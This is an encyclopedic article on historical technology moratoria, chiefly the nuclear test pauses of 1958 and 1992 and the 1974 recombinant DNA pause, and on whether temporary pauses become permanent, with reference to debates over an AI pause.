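# Historical technology moratoria and whether temporary pauses become permanent

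## What a moratorium is and the ways it can end

A technology moratorium is a halt to a defined activity that is declared and presented as temporary by those who impose it. Since 1958, governments and scientists have declared moratoria on nuclear weapons tests, genetic engineering, nuclear power, human cloning and research on dangerous viruses. Some lasted a few months, while others have run for decades or become treaties and criminal law. Interest in this history has grown since 2023, when many people called for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems and critics replied that such a pause might never end.

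The word "moratorium" comes from the law of debt. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, found only one definition in the Oxford English Dictionary, which was legal permission for a debtor to postpone payment for a certain time. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) defines a moratorium as a temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity. By this definition, a moratorium cannot be permanent and needs either a fixed term, usually with a clause allowing extension by agreement, or an event that ends it. Arms controllers use the word more narrowly. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

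### Moratoria, bans, halts and funding pauses

A ban is a prohibition with no stated end. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to the debate over reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, similarly describes bans as permanent and moratoria as lasting until certain conditions hold. In a de facto halt, an activity stops although it remains legal, for instance because safety rules have made it too expensive. A funding pause stops public money but leaves privately funded work legal.

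Politicians blur these distinctions. Cook-Deegan found that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Conversely, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis observed that many scientists who accept a temporary prohibition on heritable genome editing avoid the word. A search for "moratorium" will therefore turn up some bans and miss some pauses.

US policy on fetal research went through most of these forms in twenty years, as Cook-Deegan recounts. In 1974 Congress suspended research on living fetuses before or after abortion, except to help the fetus survive, until a national commission had made recommendations. This moratorium had an exit condition, an event or finding that is supposed to end it. The commission reported, and the health department turned most of its advice into regulations, which allowed the government to fund research on in vitro fertilisation only after an Ethics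 Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board closed in 1980, when its budget went to a new presidential commission. A later health secretary, Otis Bowen, meant to charter another board but left office just before signing. Federal money for the research stopped because there was no board to review it, although no official had declared a pause. Private clinics continued the work with fees and donations. Congress's research arm concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

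Congress also imposed a new moratorium on fetal research in 1985, repeated it in 1988 and dropped it in 1993. Cook-Deegan judges that these limits looked temporary only because the laws containing them expire unless Congress re-enacts them. The sponsors of the limits wanted to end federal funding permanently.

Such cases complicate the question of whether temporary pauses become permanent. A ban that was meant to be permanent from the start is not evidence that they do, even if it was called a moratorium. A de facto halt has no stated end date, so it cannot outlast one. A funding pause may last for decades while the work continues elsewhere.

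### What to record about each case

Seven facts about each case allow a comparison, as an invented example can show. Suppose that on 1 January 2031 a health ministry imposes a six-month halt on all experiments that alter a certain family of viruses. On 1 July 2031 the halt expires, and the ministry issues interim rules that allow low-risk experiments under licence but keep the riskier ones suspended. On 1 January 2034 full rules allow the riskier experiments under licence too.

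| Fact | The invented case |
|---|---|
| Who imposed it | A national health ministry |
| What it covered | All experiments that alter one family of viruses, with public or private money |
| Stated term | Six months from 1 January 2031 |
| Exit condition | None apart from the date |
| Default at expiry | The experiments resume |
| Actual length | Six months to the interim rules, three years to the full rules |
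| Ending | Replacement by rules |

A moratorium's default at expiry is what happens if nobody acts when its stated term runs out. If the activity resumes by default, supporters of the moratorium must find the votes to extend it. Otherwise, supporters of the technology must find the votes to lift it.

A vague exit condition can have the same effect as making continued prohibition the default. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception* considers a moratorium that would last until the world has good governance for sunlight reflection. Even states that want good governance might disagree about whether it requires a certain level of scientific understanding, a voting rule or something else. Without a time limit on those talks, the moratorium could last far longer than its makers expected.

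The scope of a moratorium is easy to misremember, and only the original document can settle it. For example, in 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention invited governments to consider guidance against climate-related geoengineering. The invitation was non-binding and explicitly allowed some small-scale research, but as Just Security points out, people often describe it as a moratorium on climate intervention in general.

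### Five endings

The simplest ending is resumption, in which the moratorium lapses or those who imposed it lift it, and the activity continues much as before. In replacement by rules, the activity resumes under new conditions. Scientists ended the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, in this way once they had safety guidelines. However, rules can be so strict that nobody obtains a licence, in which case the moratorium has formally ended but a de facto halt has replaced it.

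Legislators can renew a moratorium for a further term, as Congress did with the one on fetal research in 1988. If they renew it often enough, it can outlast many bans. A moratorium becomes a ban when it loses its end date or exit condition. A legislature can remove these openly, but the change can also happen without a vote. In 1982 the members of the international whaling convention paused commercial whaling pending a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks, and Just Security describes the pause as a ban in practice today.

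A moratorium collapses through violation when one party resumes the forbidden activity and the others no longer feel bound. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed this way in 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again. But a violation does not always have this effect. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became children, researchers called for an international moratorium.

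A moratorium's purpose affects how it is likely to end. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) examines twelve historical moratoria and proposes three ideal types: those that buy time to assess and manage a risk, those that mark a position in a conflict of principle, and those that help negotiators reach a bargain. Completing a risk assessment gives everyone an occasion to lift the moratorium, but a conflict of principle offers no such occasion because no experiment will settle a question such as whether cloning a person is wrong.

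### How long a pause lasted

In the invented virus case, an opponent of pauses can correctly say that a six-month pause lasted three years, and a supporter can correctly say that it ended on the promised day. If the first licensed laboratory started work on 1 October 2031, nine months is also defensible. It is therefore useful to give two figures, the length of the complete stop and the time until all the work it covered could go ahead.

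Start dates cause similar problems. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, opens with a 45-year gap in new US nuclear plants, from 1978 to 2023. The essay says in its first footnote that this measure is unfair, because it runs from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another. Construction of the later plant began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts is 35 years.

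A pause that is still in force has only a minimum length, and this distorts averages. Take five pauses. Three have ended, after one, two and three years, and two are still running after 20 and 30 years. The average of the finished pauses is two years. If the unfinished ones count at their length so far, the average of all five is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 20 + 30) / 5 = 11.2 years,

and even that figure is too low, because two of the five numbers are still growing. Statisticians call such unfinished durations right-censored. The median copes better: it is three years here, however long the two survivors last. So does the share of pauses that outlived a given age. Two of the five, or 40 per cent, were still in force after their third year, and nothing that happens later can change that.

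### Barnett's two classes

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett broadly divided technology moratoria into those that end quickly and those that later become indefinite legal bans. His examples of the first kind were the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974, the 2014 US pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible), and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of the second were the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which he saw as leading to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the many national moratoria on human cloning and on germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit. He thought it unclear whether these bans would ever end, unless they became impossible to enforce.

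Barnett drew on this history, along with reasons specific to AI, to argue that a temporary AI pause could become indefinite. He used "indefinite" to describe a pause that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date, but would not necessarily be permanent.

The division sorts moratoria by how they ended and pays little attention to how they began. This is a weakness, as in the case of germline editing. In the 1990s, according to Cook-Deegan, the US committee that reviewed gene therapy stated that it would "not at present" consider germline proposals. German law made the same intervention a crime. The American wording left room for a change of policy, so it can fairly count as a pause. The German statute was a ban from the day it took effect, so it is not evidence that pauses turn into bans. Nuclear testing raises a different difficulty. It resumed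 between the 1958 moratorium and the 1963 treaty, so treating the two as one continuous stop requires justification.

### Choosing the cases

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed a much wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas wrote elsewhere that his longlist had about 160 candidates, many of which needed further study. The candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", weather weapons, an early Soviet computer network and a design by the physicist Edward Teller for a ten-gigaton bomb. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

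The causes, like the cases, vary. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms by decree for 250 years. Elsewhere Maas points to cost, bureaucratic infighting, diplomatic haggling and earlier investments that drew money away from an alternative. In a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Some of his explanations are open to doubt. He says early electric cars declined because people preferred petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol.

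Maas thinks that such a survey undercounts restraint. People remember dangerous weapons that exist, while proposals that nobody built become footnotes or leave no public record. Historians may also overlook that a state gave up a technology out of caution, because later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. Still, few of these cases began with a declared temporary stop. They are evidence that societies can do without a tempting technology, but weak evidence about whether a temporary pause will end on schedule.

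Other lists have stricter inclusion rules but a bigger problem, because they include only cases of restraint. They can help explain how restraint works but cannot show how often it happens. One such list, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, collects situations in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. In AI Impacts' table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the three cases its researchers investigated are all listed as continuing "to Present", and the start date for geoengineering is given as either 1974 or 2006. Whether these cases involved restraint is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives as its biggest doubt about the three cases who could have captured the value, and so who was tempted.

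A count of moratoria can make pauses look more or less durable than they are, because some cases are better known than others. Long moratoria stay in the news, while people forget short ones after they lapse. Cambridge, Massachusetts, rescinded a local moratorium on recombinant DNA research in early 1977, and several other local governments had passed similar ordinances, but Barnett's list omits them. Leaving out such cases makes pauses look more durable than they are. A list of only the moratoria in force today exaggerates their durability further. If a new one-year pause began every year for thirty years, alongside a single pause that lasted all thirty, half the pauses in force on any given day would be long, though only one of the 31 pauses was. Pauses look less durable than they are when writers cite the 1974 recombinant DNA pause because it makes a good story of scientists who stopped,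 wrote rules and went back to work, or when a project dies during a pause and leaves no record.

With so few famous cases, the share of moratoria that became indefinite depends heavily on which cases are counted. Barnett lists three moratoria in each of his two classes, so half of them became indefinite. Excluding the 1958 test moratorium because it collapsed lowers the share to two in five. Keeping it and adding commercial whaling and the three-month German nuclear moratorium of 2011, which Barnett cites as a pause that grew into a phase-out, raises the share to five in eight.

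## Nuclear weapons tests from 1958 to 2026

Barnett gives the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one example of a pause that became an indefinite ban. It outlasted its stated term of one year but then collapsed, and the treaty of 1963 banned only some of the tests that the moratorium had stopped. The nine-month moratorium that the US Congress imposed in 1992 fits his description better, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since.

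### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 a US hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the predicted yield. Its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Test-ban talks began the next year and soon stalled over verification, according to the U.S. Department of State's short history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin argued in 1956 that nobody could test in secret, so a ban needed no international controls. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that other countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions.

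The moratorium grew out of separate national promises. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers continued. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US records. That summer, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a control system of 170 to 180 land posts and ten ships. They accepted that some tremors would need on-site inspection.

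In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered on 22 August to suspend US tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States could then extend the suspension one year at a time if the inspection system was working and there was satisfactory progress on other arms control. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet government complained that both countries were still testing, declared itself free of its own pledge and began a new series of tests.

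Negotiations opened on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing that day or shortly before, but Soviet tests continued until 3 November. On 7 November, Eisenhower announced that these tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he continued the suspension "for the time being" (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). All three powers then stopped testing completely. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests worldwide in 1958 and none in 1959.

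The three governments never signed a joint text, relying instead on public statements that differed in detail and carried reservations. When the one-year American pledge was about to expire in 1959, Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and added two months, Time magazine reported. He let the extended term lapse on 31 December. *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated a promise not to test unless the Western powers did. The moratorium therefore had no stated term from January 1960, and it lasted another twenty months with each side holding back only as long as the other did.

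France had never joined the moratorium. It insisted on testing until the powers agreed on nuclear disarmament, and it exploded its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960. Two more French tests followed that year and a fourth on 25 April 1961. Three weeks later the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume testing. The negotiations were also in trouble. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which wrecked a Paris summit where the leaders might have signed a treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

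American support for the moratorium was weakening too. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of Kennedy-era records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed the new president, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing because they thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings about ending it. Some officials suspected that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret.

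On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested on 1 September. The French tests are a weak explanation, because France had not tested since April. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, later said that the Soviet Union resumed because it could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development. A halt to testing favours whichever side has already learned more, which gives the other side a reason to break it.

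On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan responded by offering an immediate end to atmospheric tests (*Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, 1961). Two days later, after further Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American tests to restart underground and kept the offer open until 9 September (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first of these American tests took place about two weeks after the Soviet resumption. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 58 megatons. The United States also resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. There were 178 tests worldwide in 1962, the most in any year.

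All three powers had stopped for 34 months, almost three times the year that Eisenhower first offered.

### What the 1963 treaty banned and left legal

The experience made the US government wary of another open-ended pause. In January 1963, Kennedy delayed some tests to help the talks but ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The Soviet Union would still allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven.

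The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. In July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and water, where both sides trusted their own instruments to detect tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text within ten days of starting talks.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, prohibits all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, including those for peaceful purposes. It also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. Other underground tests remained legal, as did designing and producing weapons. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have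 jeopardised its supreme interests.

Most testing moved underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. In August 1963, the month the United States signed, its military was already preparing underground tests of higher yield. More than 1,400 of the 2,056 tests in the Arms Control Association's tally took place after 1963.

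Barnett's claim that the treaty "later codified" a moratorium on above-ground tests is therefore misleading. The moratorium had also covered underground tests, and it had ended almost two years before the treaty was signed. His reading has some support, since the same three governments took part in both, and Eisenhower had offered the moratorium to help the negotiations that eventually produced the treaty. The moratorium resembles those that Herzog and Parson describe as aids to a bargain. But the governments that signed in 1963 had resumed testing and could have continued. They chose to permanently ban the tests that they could monitor and do without, and they kept conducting the rest. In a count of pauses that became permanent, the moratorium is better recorded as a collapse and the treaty as a separate ban.

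### The nine-month moratorium of 1992

The Soviet Union was again the first to pause testing. The United States had not joined its unilateral moratorium in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the United States carried out fourteen tests and the Soviet Union none, and Soviet testing resumed the next year. Protesters in Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet test site was, then forced Soviet leaders to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. The site closed in August 1991, and on 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which his Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, extended. France announced its own moratorium in April 1992.

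Congress then imposed a moratorium on US tests through a spending law, *Public Law 102-377* (1992), despite opposition from President George H. W. Bush's administration. Bush signed the law on 2 October, after the last US test on 23 September. Section 507 set out three stages.

| Period | Rule for US underground tests |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 15, and no more than five in the period covered by each annual report |
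| After 30 September 1996 | None, unless another state tests after that date |

In the middle stage, the president had to send Congress a report on the planned tests and then wait 90 days, during which Congress could block them. Most of the tests had to be for installing modern safety features, such as explosives that are less likely to detonate by accident. The president could add one reliability test per reporting period after certifying that it was vital to national security. Britain could conduct one test per period in Nevada, which counted towards the American limit.

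The complete prohibition ended on 1 July 1993, but testing still could not resume if the president did nothing. The law also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by September 1996. The nine-month ban was only the first stage of a measure that already contained a longer prohibition. As with the congressional limits on fetal research, a short initial term is poor evidence that the sponsors wanted a short stop.

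President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and again in 1994 and 1995, without using any of the 15 permitted tests. He did so although China tested seven times between 1993 and 1996 and France resumed testing in 1995. France carried out six tests before stopping permanently in January 1996.

The 1992 law's exit condition was met in May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Under the law's wording, this lifted the American prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing. By December 2026, its pause had lasted 34 years.

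### Why extending it was easy

Clinton faced less pressure to test than Eisenhower had. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the arsenals were shrinking. The United States could also draw on results from more than a thousand tests, while China had carried out only 45 when it stopped testing.

The weapons laboratories gradually found other ways to do much of what tests had done. In a programme called stockpile stewardship, scientists take ageing warheads apart, study their materials and use supercomputers to model how the weapons would behave. They check the models against new laboratory experiments and records of old tests. Some of the experiments are subcritical, meaning that chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. This work helps to explain why later presidents did not resume testing, but it explains Clinton's first extension less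 well because the laboratories had yet to build most of the tools.

Congress also paid to keep the pause reversible, which made it less risky and made another year's delay easier for supporters of testing to accept. It set aside about $211 million for 1994 under *50 USC 2531* to maintain the Nevada site and the technical ability to resume underground tests. The same provision forbids spending to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere.

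These conditions limit how far the case applies to other technologies. The United States stopped explosive testing but kept its weapons and continued to study them by other means. A pause that stopped the research itself would require its participants to give up more.

### The comprehensive treaty and the threat to resume

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. The United States was the first to sign, on 24 September 1996. However, the treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a specified list has ratified it, and nine have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

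The treaty had 188 signatures by October 2026, according to Daryl Kimball's speech in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Its monitoring network already operates, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. Until then, the worldwide halt depends largely on national moratoria. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017.

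In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some listeners thought he wanted explosive tests, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and does so constantly without nuclear explosions. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that full US tests would lead other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up. Tsarapkin reasoned the same way in 1961, but from the position of the country that was behind.

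The dispute then turned to very small explosions. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a low-yield test at Lop Nur in June 2020, and it has also accused Russia of low-yield testing. Kimball, whose organisation supports the treaty, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that seismic data on the Chinese event were inconclusive. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, which it said would help improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" explosion, one in an underground space that muffles the shock.

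Kimball warned on 9 October that an American nuclear test would probably lead other countries to test. History partly supports him. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed within about two weeks, but the later tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not lead any of the five older nuclear powers to resume. The Trump administration was meanwhile pursuing another response to its suspicions. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the administration was pressing China to agree that each country could visit the other's nuclear sites.

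## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, eleven American scientists who had no power to enforce a moratorium asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain genetic engineering experiments. Most of the work resumed after seven months, and Barnett lists this pause among those that ended quickly. But some experiments stayed off limits for almost eight years, and the rules that followed restricted work the pause had never covered.

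### Joining DNA from different organisms

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes that leave short "sticky" ends. Pieces with matching ends join readily. To clone, or copy, a gene, a researcher can attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacteria then copy the gene as they multiply. If they also use the gene, they can make its product, such as insulin.

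The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Strains of it live in the human gut and can exchange genes with disease-causing bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told the class that she planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

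In the summer of 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog DNA in *E. coli*. Their success made the medical promise and the hazard more concrete. Scientists at a conference that June had already voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

### What the 1974 letter deferred

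The committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Type 1 experiments would create plasmids that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins.
- Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

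All other recombinant DNA work could continue. The committee asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to put DNA from animal cells into bacteria, because such DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses.

The pause had no end date and was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Such a loose condition could have kept the pause going for years, especially as the committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". However, the committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975, where scientists could decide whether to resume, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee that would write guidelines.

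Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. This is plausible because the moratorium covered only two narrow types of experiment in a small field, although the letter provided for no inspections. Commercial competition continued during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974. Cohen and Boyer, whose work the patent covered, had both signed the letter.

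### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting was held at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from US research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar organisations abroad and 21 from the press. Attendance was by invitation, mostly for people doing or planning recombinant DNA research and for experts on its hazards. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks Meselson would have helped the meeting understand the threat of such weapons.

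The organisers limited the meeting's decisions to laboratory safety and left aside germ warfare, the genetic alteration of people and the ownership of genes, although ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subjects on the programme. One of the few non-scientists there recalled that their job was to warn the researchers how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. In 2000 this participant brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar. They agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the discussion to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

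The participants decided to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids that cannot survive or spread outside it. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues defined four levels of containment.

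| Risk | Main physical safeguards | Bacteria and plasmids | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking | Existing ones | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
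| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out | Ones with a weakened ability to multiply outside the laboratory | Cloning DNA from mammals |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested ones that can grow only in the laboratory | Giving a highly virulent germ resistance to further antibiotics |

The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. The participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed with suitable containment.

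Participants at the Asilomar conference deferred three groups of experiments: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The 1974 pause had already covered toxin genes. The participants also tightened the rules on some work outside the pause. Scientists who wanted to clone mammalian DNA now needed weakened bacteria, which researchers were still developing.

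### From recommendations to NIH rules

The NIH advisory committee argued over three versions of detailed guidelines before it agreed on one in December 1975. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled that the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists" and that some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

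Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, as NIH (1976) acknowledged, and they still prohibited some experiments. They were not law, but scientists who ignored them could lose their funding. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Yi notes, however, that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

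Britain wrote looser rules and developed them case by case. In 1976 a European advisory committee compared the American and British systems and left each country to choose between them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

On 7 July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in the city, and its own scientists disagreed about the danger. The moratorium covered experiments that needed the two highest levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines, P3 and P4. Less restricted work continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, complained about this in *Current Opinion* (1976) and doubted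 that the permitted work was any safer.

The council also created a board to review the hazards. The city manager filled it with residents, among them a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor, because informed scientists had probably already made up their minds (City of Cambridge, 1976). In the autumn the council unanimously extended the moratorium for three months. Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the chairman of the citizens' group said the scientists had agreed to the extension.

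The board heard about 75 hours of testimony and unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a total ban, and when that failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules on 7 February 1977. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who had guided the rules through, said that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

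The three-month moratorium lasted seven months, but it delayed little research. Dalton reported in *Vellucci Calls For Extension Of DNA Ban* that, in early January, Harvard's P3 laboratory was still months from completion, while MIT's had been ready for two weeks. On that timing, MIT lost about seven weeks. For the most hazardous experiments, however, the pause became a ban with no end date. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited any experiment that needed stricter safeguards than P3 containment and a specially weakened strain of *E. coli*.

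### Failed bills and relaxed rules

Members of the US Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was complete. Two passed committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A narrower bill in 1980, which would have made private companies report their work, also failed.

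Fredrickson thought that strong appeals from scientists had cooled legislators' enthusiasm. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* partly credits the success of the NIH guidelines. Both explanations can be true, because a working system made it easier for scientists to argue that they did not need a law. The campaign was still hard on them. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations.

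Meanwhile, the guidelines proved hard to relax. Fredrickson believed they needed revision within six months of their release. Their authors had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. Opponents demanded hearings and environmental reviews, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. The guidelines stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

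According to Fredrickson, the revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and, unlike the first version, included a way to make further changes. Johnson (1982) records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines altogether.

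That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. The NIH committee instead voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The version published that April replaced the remaining prohibitions with a requirement for review before an experiment began.

### How long the pause lasted

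The pause can therefore have several lengths, counted from the publication of the letter.

| End point | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar participants agree that most work can resume | 27 February 1975 | 7 months |
| NIH issues its guidelines | 23 June 1976 | 23 months |
| The first relaxed guidelines take effect | 2 January 1979 | 4 years 5 months |
| NIH exempts research with *E. coli* K-12 | July 1981 | 6 years 11 months |
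| Review replaces the last prohibitions | April 1982 | 7 years 9 months |

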